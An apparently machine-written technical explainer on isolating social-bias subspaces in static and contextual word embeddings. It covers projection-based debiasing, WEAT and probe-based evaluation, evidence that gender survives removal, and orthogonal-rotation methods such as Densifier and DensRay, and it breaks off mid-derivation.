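# Isolating bias subspaces in contextual word embeddings with regularisation and structured models

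## Contextual embeddings and the idea of a bias subspace

A language model represents words as vectors, long lists of numbers called embeddings. It learns these vectors from large collections of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vectors also reflect social patterns in the text. For example, "nurse" appears near "she" more often than "engineer" does, and American liberals and conservatives write about immigrants in different terms. A bias subspace is a small set of directions in embedding space that encodes one such social distinction. Researchers first looked for these subspaces with lists of gendered words. Later methods use penalties that keep directions at right angles, penalties that switch off whole dimensions, and models of networks. In *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze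 (2022) combined all three to find a subspace for political ideology in the language model BERT, without a word list or labels for the politics of each text.

### Static and contextual embeddings

Older embeddings are static, meaning that each word has one fixed vector. Word2vec and GloVe are the best-known examples, and the word2vec vectors trained on Google News have 300 numbers per word. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, "mouse" can mean a rodent or a device, but a static embedding has a single vector for both. A contextual embedding depends on the whole sentence, so "mouse" has different vectors next to "cheese" and next to "keyboard". ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, all from 2018 and 2019, made contextual embeddings standard, and much of the research on bias subspaces concerns them. Each layer of these models produces its own vector for every word. The base version of BERT has twelve layers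 and 768 numbers per vector.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the vectors of the same word across sentences, in each layer of the three models, using words that appear in at least five different sentences. Vectors of the same word were less alike in higher layers. On average, the best single vector for a word explained less than 5% of the variance in its contextual vectors, in every layer of every model, after correcting for the similarity between random words. The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which hardly have several meanings, so the variety of surrounding sentences seems to matter more than the number of senses.

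That leaves an analyst with thousands of vectors for a word and no obvious one to compare. The usual remedy is to average. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, sampled sentences that contain a given word, ran each through the model, and took the mean of the word's vectors within one layer:

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

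The mean did better on tests of word similarity than the smallest or largest value of each number, and much better than giving the model the word alone. Averaging over more sentences helped. The lowest layers of BERT gave the best averages when there were few sentences, but somewhat higher layers did as well with up to a million, presumably because their greater spread had by then averaged out. The averages from the larger, 24-layer BERT beat both word2vec and GloVe on all four tests. This is compatible with Ethayarajh's 5%, because an average discards most of the variation between sentences and keeps what is stable about the word.

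Measured bias still depends on the choice of layer and sentences. Bommasani and colleagues found that it varied a great deal from layer to layer, even when they used the same measure. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) argues that it is a type error to speak of the bias of contextual vectors without naming the text, since BERT's vectors for New York Times articles will differ in gender bias from its vectors for text from elsewhere. Hofmann and colleagues used this dependence to compare online forums. They averaged the vectors for each political concept separately in each forum, so that "immigrants" has one vector per forum, and studied the differences between those vectors.

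### Directions, projection and the orthogonal complement

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For vectors of length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A direction is a vector of length one. A subspace is the set of all vectors one can get by adding multiples of a few directions, such as a line (from one direction) or a plane (from two non-parallel directions).

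In a two-dimensional example, the gender direction is g = (1, 0) and a word has the vector w = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so the projection of w onto g, the part of w that lies along the gender direction, is 0.6g = (0.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8), which lies in the orthogonal complement of g, the set of all vectors at right angles to g. Here, that is the vertical axis. A second word at (−0.6, 0.8) would also become (0, 0.8). Removing the gender component makes words identical if they differed only along g, whatever the reason for the difference.

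For a subspace with several directions b₁ to b_k, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the projection is the sum of the separate projections:

v_B = (v·b₁)b₁ + … + (v·b_k)b_k

The remainder is v − v_B. In real embeddings, the directions of interest rarely line up with single coordinates. Gender, for example, is spread over many of the 300 or 768 coordinates, so no single coordinate captures it.

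### The procedure of 2016

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, set out the method that most later work extends or criticises. They started from ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as she and he, daughter and son, and Mary and John, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences are not parallel, because some words have other senses ("man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" is also a verb), each pair has its own associations, and any finite body of text adds noise.

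Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis to get one direction from the ten imperfect ones. This technique finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component explained most of the variance in the ten word2vec differences, far more than it does for ten random vectors. They took it as the gender direction, but noted that the subspace could have more dimensions.

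The researchers then debiased the embeddings in two steps. "Neutralize" subtracts the gender projection from every word that ought to be neutral and rescales the result to length one. To identify the neutral words, the researchers picked out 218 gender-specific words by hand with the help of dictionary definitions, trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the three million terms, and treated the rest as neutral. "Equalize" then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" until they differ only along the gender direction, so that a neutralized word such as "babysit" is equally distant from both. This step also erases the difference that makes "grandfather a regulation" more likely than "grandmother a regulation".

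Crowd workers judged the 150 best she–he analogies from the vectors before and after the gender direction was removed. A majority of workers found a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before removal and 6% afterwards. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the original vectors gave "nurse" and the altered ones gave "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points. These are good results, but the analogies were generated from the she–he difference, which is nearly the direction that the procedure had deleted. They therefore show only that this direction is gone, and the vectors may still encode gender in other ways.

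Applying the procedure to contextual vectors requires sentences as well as words. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, sampled sentences containing a gendered word, swapped the word for its counterpart, and took the difference between ELMo's two vectors. One component again stood out, though less sharply than in word2vec. They also computed what Bolukbasi and colleagues call direct bias, the average absolute cosine between occupation words and the gender direction, and got 0.03 for ELMo and 0.08 for word2vec. Some of that difference may come from dimension alone, since a random vector has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with a fixed direction in 300 dimensions and about 0.025 in 1,024, the size of an ELMo layer. A classifier trained on 1,000 stereotyped words still predicted the gender association of other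 words from their ELMo vectors with about 86% accuracy.

ELMo's lowest layer is an exception because it is in effect a static lookup table. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that the difference between "he" and "she" gives a strong gender direction in that layer, and that projecting it out there made the model's inferences about gender more neutral. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) reports that removing a random direction instead, as a control, changed the scores by no more than 3%.

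### Is the subspace linear?

The 2016 procedure assumes that gender bias lies in a flat subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), though there is no obvious reason why a complicated social phenomenon should have this structure. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) named this assumption the linear subspace hypothesis and pointed out that nobody had tested it.

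Their test uses kernel principal component analysis, which maps the word vectors into a much larger space with a non-linear function and then runs the ordinary procedure there. A flat subspace in the larger space corresponds to a curved surface in the original one, so if gender bias lay on a curved surface, the kernel version should isolate and remove more of it than the ordinary version. Vargas and Cotterell tried several kernels, the functions that define the larger space, on word2vec and GloVe vectors. After each removal, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the gender of 4,000 others. They also counted the male words among each profession's 100 nearest neighbours and correlated that count with the profession's original bias.

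| Measure | Vectors | Before removal | Linear | RBF kernel | Sigmoid kernel | Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | word2vec | 0.974 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.720 |
| Classifier accuracy | GloVe | 0.978 | 0.757 | 0.754 | 0.753 | 0.914 |
| Correlation for professions | word2vec | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.678 | 0.675 | 0.708 |
| Correlation for professions | GloVe | 0.758 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.680 | 0.715 |

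The non-linear versions did no better than the linear one, and the Laplace kernel did worse. Results were much the same on WEAT, which compares how close two groups of words lie to two groups of attributes. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption, though they noted that another non-linear technique might do better.

The comparison is weaker evidence of how much of the bias the subspace holds. After linear removal, the classifier still scored 0.70 to 0.76, where guessing would give 0.5 because there were equal numbers of male and female words. The linear subspace captures about as much of the bias as these particular nonlinear ones, but all of them miss some. The experiment also covers only static vectors, so Hofmann and colleagues are extrapolating, though reasonably, when they cite it in support of a linear subspace in BERT.

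### Isolating a subspace and removing it

The literature often conflates removing bias with studying it, though the two aims call for different standards. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove gender bias from word vectors so that software built on them would not amplify it. Hofmann and colleagues wanted to study ideological bias, and they use the subspace to examine political reasoning. They describe their use of "bias" as neutral and leave the question of harm to other researchers.

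To remove a bias, the subspace must capture all of it. The subspace can also contain some unrelated information, as long as the vectors remain useful. For studying a bias, the priorities are nearly reversed, because researchers would mistake unrelated information in the subspace for ideology and misinterpret the results, while leaving a trace of the bias outside does less damage. Hofmann and colleagues aim for the stricter goal of a subspace that contains all the relevant information and nothing else.

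Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that one can still recover gender from supposedly neutral words after debiasing, and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) says they found that the methods hide bias rather than eliminate it. This is strong evidence against using projection to remove bias, but it does little to undermine using the gender direction to measure it. In the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the positions of occupations along the she–he direction correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations were, and word2vec and GloVe placed the occupations in much the same order.

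### Three difficulties for later methods

The 2016 procedure starts with a hand-written word list, and the choice of words affects the result. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers and measured how close several "female" lists were to a set of unpleasant words. The results were similar across lists in embeddings trained on reviews of romance novels, but varied widely in embeddings trained on reviews of history and biography. Some lists also contained stereotypes, such as one for domestic work that included "mom".

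Gender is also the easy case because English has many matched pairs for it. Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) note in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* that every other social group needs its own pairs, and that these go out of date. They instead used 15 pairs for warmth and 15 for competence, two dimensions that social psychologists use to describe stereotypes. In static vectors, their results were close to those of group-specific lists for gender, race and age. This method needs fewer lists, but it still needs some. It is hard to see what the pairs would be for ideology, because both sides use the word "immigrants" but differ in what they say about immigrants.

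Principal component analysis also ranks directions by variance, not meaning, so the leading component may not capture the social distinction being studied. Antoniak and Mimno checked theirs by hand, ranking the whole vocabulary by similarity to it. The risk is greater with contextual vectors. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) swapped the gendered words in 400 sentences, compared ELMo's vectors for the occupations, and found two strong components where GloVe has one. The first separated male from female contexts, and the second separated occupations like lawyer and developer from ones like cashier and nurse. Keeping only the first would miss the occupational stereotype. GPT-2 poses a different problem because its vectors crowd into a narrow cone. Ethayarajh found that in most of its layers, a single direction accounts for about 30% of the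 variation in a word's vectors, largely because all words share that direction. Unless the analyst first subtracts what the vectors have in common, their leading component may be little more than the axis of the cone.

Contextual embeddings also mix social information with syntax and topic. The method works as well as it does for gender because swapping "he" for "she" leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, but no such swap exists for the politics of a forum. Two forums may have different average vectors for "immigrants" because one describes them as victims and the other as criminals, but also because one mostly discusses court rulings and the other farm work, or because the word plays different grammatical roles in their sentences. Averaging reduces the effect of individual sentences but doesn't remove these consistent differences in topic and grammar. To isolate the political part,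 Hofmann and colleagues needed a signal from outside the text that tracks ideology more closely than it tracks grammar, and they used the overlap in users between political forums on Reddit.

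## Measuring whether a subspace has been separated

If a subspace holds all the information about a social distinction and nothing else, a classifier should be able to detect the distinction inside the subspace but not outside it, and removing the subspace should not affect the model's other abilities. Researchers check this with four kinds of measure. Association tests compare groups of words, probes test whether the distinction can be predicted from the vectors, geometric measures compare directions, and utility measures check how well the model still handles ordinary language. Each can give a good score to a subspace that has not been separated.

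### Association between groups of words

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words such as "flower" and "pleasant", and put cosine similarity in place of reaction time. WEAT needs two equal groups of target words, X and Y (such as male and female names), and two groups of attribute words, A and B (such as career and family words). Each target word w gets a score:

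s(w) = mean cosine of w with A − mean cosine of w with B

The test statistic is the sum of these scores over X minus the sum over Y. The effect size divides the difference in means by the spread:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A permutation test then gives the significance. It pools the target words and splits them into two equal groups in every possible way. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

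In an example with invented cosines, X is "engineer", Y is "nurse", A is "he" and B is "she". "Engineer" has a cosine of 0.5 with "he" and 0.3 with "she", so its score is 0.2. "Nurse" has cosines of 0.2 and 0.6, so its score is −0.4. The test statistic is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6. The mean of the two scores is −0.1 and each lies 0.3 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.3 and the effect size is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.

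An effect size of 2 is the largest possible, but it means very little here because, with one word per group, it is always 2 or −2 unless the scores are equal. Scores of 0.001 and −0.001 would have given the same result. Two words can be split in only two ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/2. Eight names on each side allow 12,870 splits, so the p-value can fall below 0.0001. Even with more names, the effect size can be large when the cosines barely differ, because it measures the separation between the groups relative to their spread.

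In GloVe vectors, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 for the association of male names with career words and female names with family words, and 1.41 for European American names with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant ones. They warned against comparing these effect sizes with those from the psychological tests, because the "subjects" here are words, not people. In a related test, the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those occupations in the United States, so the associations track real differences between occupations, at least in static vectors.

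May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, extended WEAT to sentences. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into bland templates such as "This is Katie" and applies the same formulas to the sentence vectors. The career–family effect was 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors but 0.08, and not significant, for BERT. Other results suggest that the test works poorly on BERT, so the lower figure may not mean less bias. BERT's p-value was 0.00001 for the association of men with maths and women with art, but 0.14 when science replaced maths, though the two stereotypes are almost the same. May and colleagues suspected that cosine similarity is a poor measure for these models, and cautioned that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that Ethayarajh and colleagues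 proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

### The probabilities of "he" and "she"

BERT learned language by predicting hidden words, so its predictions offer a measure of association that needs no cosines. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, hid the first word of "he is a programmer" and recorded the probability that BERT gave to "he" in that place. Since BERT may favour "he" whatever the job, they then hid "programmer" too and recorded the probability again. They did the same for "she" and took the difference of the logarithms:

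bias = log [P(he | programmer) / P(he | job hidden)] − log [P(she | programmer) / P(she | job hidden)]

Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2 when the sentence contains "programmer", and 0.4 and 0.2 when the job is masked. "He" is three times as likely as "she" in the first case and twice as likely in the second. "Programmer" therefore raises the ratio by a factor of 1.5, and the bias is log 1.5, or about 0.41. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) uses the same ratio without the logarithm, and adds the two pronouns' probabilities to check whether the template is natural.

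Kurita and colleagues compared this score with WEAT on five sets of words. They found no significant association in BERT for any set using WEAT, but found one for all five using the template score. However, 80.0% of positive personality traits and 78.9% of negative ones also had a stronger association with "he" under the template score. Because these percentages are so close, this may be a general tilt towards "he" that the correction did not remove. The wording of the template also affects the score, as *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) points out. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that changing the template or the choice of embedding can make bias measures incompatible.

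The template score is useful for testing a bias subspace because it is computed from the model's output. If deleting the subspace does not change the score, the model probably did not use that subspace to predict pronouns.

### Probes inside and outside the subspace

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from embeddings. Testing a subspace takes two probes, one trained on the projections v_B and one on the remainders v − v_B. If the separation is complete, the first probe does as well as one trained on the full vectors, and the second does no better than guessing. The strict version of this second condition for linear classifiers is called linear guardedness. If both probes do well, the subspace contains the information, but so do the remainders. Hofmann and colleagues had no labels, so they scored their subspace by how well it predicted links between forums.

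Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, show why the second probe is needed. They trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, then trained linear probes to tell its vectors for male words from those for female words. A probe on all 768 coordinates was just above 92% accurate. The best single coordinate reached more than 77% by itself, but it was not a lone "gender unit", because a probe on the other 767 coordinates still scored above 92%. Deleting the best coordinate would therefore have removed almost none of the gender information.

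A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because the information may be absent or the probe may have been too simple or trained on too few examples. For example, a linear probe can miss a distinction that requires a curved boundary.

### Angles between directions

When researchers have two concept directions a and b, such as one for gender and one for occupation, they can measure the overlap as the cosine of the angle between them:

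cos θ = (a·b) / (length of a × length of b)

The overlap between two subspaces is the sum of the squared dot products (bᵢ·cⱼ)² over all i and j, where the vectors bᵢ form an orthonormal basis for one subspace and the vectors cⱼ form one for the other. It is zero when every direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

The cosine between two directions is quick to compute but easy to over-interpret. Random directions in 768 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, so even meaningless directions would be expected to give a small value. Perpendicular directions also do not guarantee that words' positions along them are independent. If words on the male side of a gender direction also tend to lie high on a perpendicular prestige direction, a probe can still predict gender from prestige.

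In *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) applied the geometric approach to newer models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. To get a vector for a concept such as "doctor", they pushed a model's internal activity towards that concept and recorded which features changed. Their bias score is the absolute difference between the cosines of "doctor" with "male" and with "female". Its rank correlations with established measures ranged from −0.94 to 1.00, and both extremes came from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The correlations with measures of the model's output are all values that a ranking of six items can produce, so they probably rest on very few cases. The score has therefore not been shown to agree with established measures.

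### Perplexity and GLUE

Utility measures test whether a model still handles language after a change to its embeddings. Perplexity measures how well it predicts a text of N words:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log P(each word | the words before it) )

A model that gives every word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. BERT predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, so researchers hide one word at a time and use the probability BERT gives each hidden word in the perplexity formula.

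GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a collection of nine English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a review is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers train the model on each task and average the scores.

An unchanged score on either measure is weak evidence of a clean separation. One direction out of 768 is such a small part of the space that deleting a random one would probably barely change the score either. Average scores can also hide damage in cases where the deleted information was useful, such as working out who "she" refers to. A large drop is more informative, because it suggests the subspace also held a lot of information other than the bias.

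### Gender that survives removal

The best-known case of a misleading score is in *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019). Gonen and Goldberg examined two sets of static embeddings that scored well on the usual definition of gender bias, the projection on the he–she direction. One was word2vec after the procedure of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The other was a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in its last coordinate, which is then dropped. They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and ranked the rest by their bias in the original vectors.

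They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without using the male and female labels. Their other two tests, a non-linear classifier for biased words and a count of male words among each profession's neighbours, were designed much like those Vargas and Cotterell used a year later. Basta and colleagues repeated the tests on ELMo with ten random choices of sentences, and the last column gives their averages.

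| Test | word2vec, original | word2vec, debiased | GloVe, original | GloVe, debiased | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% | 85.56% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 | 0.89 |

Most of the gender information was still there. The reason is that subtracting one direction hardly changes the distances between ordinary words. If u and v are two word vectors of length one and g is the gender direction, their dot product after the subtraction is:

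u·v − (u·g)(v·g)

If two words each have a gender component of 0.2, removing it lowers their dot product by only 0.04. "Nurse" is then no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a classifier can use those neighbours to recover its gender association.

Some of the surviving information reflects what words mean rather than prejudice. The most female-biased words in the word2vec list included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which would cluster together in any embedding that captured their meaning. The amount that survives also depends on the set-up, since the accuracy of Vargas and Cotterell's similar classifier fell to 70% on word2vec after removal. But Gonen and Goldberg's main point holds in both studies, because the classifiers scored far above the 50% expected from guessing even when the projection was zero. ELMo looks less biased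 than debiased word2vec in the clustering test but more biased in the test on professions, so a researcher who ran only one test would miss that the ranking depends on the test.

### From embeddings to applications

People are interested in these measures largely because they assume that less bias in the embeddings means less bias in the software built on them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption on hundreds of models with static English and Spanish vectors. They raised or lowered the bias of the vectors by dropping selected sentences from the training text or by moving stereotyped pairs of words closer together or further apart. They then measured WEAT again and trained some systems to work out whom a pronoun refers to and others to detect hate speech. They measured application bias as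 the gap in precision or recall between groups, for example between sentences with a female farmer and those with a male one. WEAT correlated fairly well with these gaps in a handful of conditions, but negatively or not at all in most.

One explanation is that WEAT and the application tests measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reran the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for the pronoun task but remained small or absent for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system had a performance gap of about 0.1 in F1, which combines precision and recall. Similarly, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a measure that had correlated strongly with application bias lost the correlation (r² = 0.025) when computed on a different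 dataset from the application's.

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compares embedding and application measures of bias across 19 contextual models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For each model, Cao and colleagues computed how much bias scores varied across groups, such as religions, and then correlated this variation between the two kinds of measure. A version of WEAT for contextual vectors correlated with the sentiment of generated text at 0.67 for race, −0.03 for gender and −0.42 for religion. When they replaced its pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender but stayed at 0.41 for race. Matching the two measures can therefore strengthen their correlation, but doesn't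 always. Application measures are also noisy. In one test, raising GPT-2's randomness setting from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of generated text with negative sentiment from 4.6% to 15.6%.

Kurita and colleagues reported a statistically significant correlation between their template score and errors in a BERT-based pronoun system. The correlation was only 0.207, so the score explained about 4% of the variation in errors.

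In more recent models, associations may also fail to predict decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that suggest high or ordinary social status. When forced to guess, seven of the eight linked elite surnames with prestigious universities and schools significantly more than common surnames. The models then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships and legal aid whose records were identical except for the name, and the effect of an elite surname was close to zero in most models. Across models, the strength of the association correlated with the effect on decisions at r = 0.201 (p = 0.633), but this is weak evidence by itself because there were only eight models and almost no effect to predict. Stronger evidence comes from Gemini 3.6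 Flash, which had the largest association but showed practically no effect on decisions. The study measured associations through prompts, not embeddings, so it bears on bias subspaces only by analogy.

### Whether a gender direction measures gender

Even a direction that passes a probe test may not measure what its name suggests. In Spanish, which has grammatical gender, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine, so a probe trained on such nouns finds a "gender" direction that has little to do with women and men.

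Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to separate the two. They collected about 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each of Spanish and French, half masculine and half feminine, and placed them in neutral templates or in sentences from Wikipedia. The difference between the average masculine and the average feminine vector gave the grammatical direction. After projecting it out, they measured two gaps along a direction for social gender. The gap between masculine and feminine nouns should vanish, while the gap between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" should remain:

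R = 1 − (noun gap after / noun gap before)

P = occupation gap after / occupation gap before

In BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, R was 0.980 and P was 0.921 with the neutral templates. The same deletion removed nearly all of one gap and little of the other. This is good evidence that the two kinds of gender lie largely in different directions. It does not show that the remaining gap is stereotype, since "actriz" refers to a woman by definition.

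The method of finding the direction mattered more than the choice of sentences. R averaged 0.930 for the simple difference of means, compared with 0.767 for a linear support vector machine and 0.442 for linear discriminant analysis, both standard classifiers. Xiao and Li conclude that neutral templates work best. The templates give the highest R for all six combinations of language and model, but Wikipedia sentences give the better balance of R and P in three of them.

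Klein and colleagues' Dutch model shows the problem within a single word. They used the probe's direction to score professions in 5,148 short sentences such as "The woman is a plumber", and checked whether the profession's vector fell on the side that matched the subject's gender. It did in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype and 43.7% of those that went against it. The form of the word had a larger effect. In counter-stereotypical sentences about women, the vector matched in 83% of cases when the profession had a feminine ending, as in "directrice", and in 9% when it had the neutral form, "directeur".

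The direction identified gendered words with 92% accuracy but mostly failed to detect that a sentence was about a woman. Klein and colleagues conclude that the model does not integrate context well, and acknowledge that their direction may blend word endings with social associations. Alternatively, the model may store the subject's gender along another direction. In either case, a profession's score on this axis is a poor guide to the gender of the person in the sentence. The model was also small, with a corpus of about 26 million words, and larger models may use context better.

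### Controls

A convincing test needs words that were not used to find the subspace. With contextual embeddings, all of a word's vectors must be held out together. If only sentences were held out, the same word would appear in both training and test data, and a probe could memorise it. Klein and colleagues had up to 200 vectors per word and kept all of each word's vectors on the same side of the split. Methods that start from word lists also need to set aside some of the list for testing.

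The second control is a random subspace of equal size. A random subspace of 10 dimensions out of 768 holds on average 1.3% of a vector's squared length, and a probe on it may do better than chance because gender is spread over so many coordinates. Researchers should draw many such subspaces, run every measure on each, and report how much the learned subspace's results differ from the random ones. Basta and colleagues similarly compared the principal components of their gender differences with those of random vectors, and found no dominant component in the random vectors. Random directions can be too easy a comparison because they usually carry less variation than a learned subspace, so matching the amount of variation as well makes the control fairer.

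The third test is to train a new probe on the complement after the subspace has been removed. The old probe can't be reused because it relied on the deleted directions and will fail even if the same information survives elsewhere. The test should include a non-linear probe, like the one that recovered gender from Gonen and Goldberg's debiased vectors. Accuracy should be compared with guessing and with the accuracy after deleting a random subspace.

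## Rotating the space so that a social signal falls on a few coordinates

Embeddings spread gender over many coordinates. In the Dutch BERT model of Klein and colleagues, five coordinates each predicted gender fairly well on their own. Rotating the space aligns the direction of interest with one axis, and researchers can then read, keep or delete that coordinate.

### Why a rotation loses nothing

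An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. Rotating two vectors u and v therefore leaves their dot product unchanged:

(Qu)·(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u·v

An orthogonal matrix Q preserves dot products, so it also preserves lengths, distances and cosines. Multiplying the transformed vectors by Qᵀ recovers the originals exactly. Orthogonal matrices can also reflect the space, which makes no difference here.

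The rotation changes how the signal is distributed across coordinates. Suppose two vectors differ by 1 along a gender direction that weights all 768 coordinates equally. Each coordinate then differs by only 1/√768, or about 0.036, which is easy to miss among the other variation. If a rotation puts this direction on the first axis, the first coordinate differs by 1 and the other 767 are the same.

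A rotation cannot reduce the number of dimensions a signal occupies, however, so if ideology fills 20 independent directions, it will need at least 20 coordinates after any rotation. Finding the right rotation is the harder problem, because a 768 × 768 orthogonal matrix has 294,528 degrees of freedom. The methods below differ mainly in how they search for it.

### Densifier

Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, introduced Densifier, which gathers a property such as sentiment into a few coordinates of static embeddings. It needs a list of words with the label +1 (positive) or −1 (negative). If e_v and e_w are the vectors of two words, Q is the rotation and P keeps only the chosen coordinates, Densifier has two objectives:

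- for pairs with different labels, maximise the sum of ‖PQ(e_v − e_w)‖
- for pairs with the same label, minimise the sum of ‖PQ(e_v − e_w)‖

One objective pushes "war" and "peace" apart on the sentiment coordinate, and another pulls "like" and "peace" together. A weight between 0 and 1 balances the two.

Densifier learns Q by stochastic gradient descent, which improves the matrix in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Each step adds a correction to Q, and the sum is generally no longer orthogonal. Densifier therefore computes the singular value decomposition of the new matrix Q′, which splits it into two orthogonal matrices U and V and a diagonal matrix S of stretch factors:

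Q′ = USVᵀ

It then drops S and continues with Q = UVᵀ, the orthogonal matrix nearest to Q′. For example, if a step produced the diagonal matrix with entries 1.1 and 1, this correction would reset the stretch factor of 1.1 to 1 and return the identity matrix.

If the procedure's steps are too large, the corrected matrix is practically a new random one, and if they are too small, training takes very long. Rothe and colleagues started with a high learning rate of 5 and multiplied it by 0.99 at each iteration. The loss typically stayed flat while the matrix changed erratically, fell steeply over about 50 iterations, and then levelled off. Training took less than five minutes.

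One coordinate was enough to capture sentiment. On a 2015 shared task that scored Twitter terms by sentiment, it had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.654 with the reference scores, compared with 0.626 for the winning system. With only 77 training words, it still reached 0.627. Principal component analysis needed about 100 dimensions to keep its performance on a similar task, and the unrotated coordinates needed about 200. Word frequency was much harder to capture, with a correlation of 0.361 in English news vectors, probably because the vectors contain little information about frequency and a rotation cannot add any.

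Rothe and colleagues also trained a tweet classifier on 4 rotated coordinates instead of all 400. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 64.6%, and training was about 44 times faster. The 4 coordinates therefore held most of the useful sentiment information. The experiments did not test how much sentiment information remained in the other 396, so they do not show that the rotation fully separated sentiment from the rest of the embedding.

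### DensRay

Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, found that squaring the distances makes the gradient steps unnecessary. Their method, DensRay, looks for a direction q of length one. Writing d for the difference e_v − e_w between two word vectors, it maximises:

α₁ × (sum of (q·d)² over pairs with different labels) − α₂ × (sum of (q·d)² over pairs with the same label)

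The weights α₁ and α₂ balance the two sums. Each square can be written as (q·d)² = qᵀ(ddᵀ)q, where ddᵀ is the matrix of all products of two coordinates of d. Since q is the same in every term, it can move outside the sums, and the problem becomes:

maximise qᵀAq, where A = α₁ × (sum of ddᵀ, different labels) − α₂ × (sum of ddᵀ, same label)

A is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that A only stretches, shrinks or flips. The factor for each one is its eigenvalue λ. If q has the components c₁, c₂ and so on along these eigenvectors, then:

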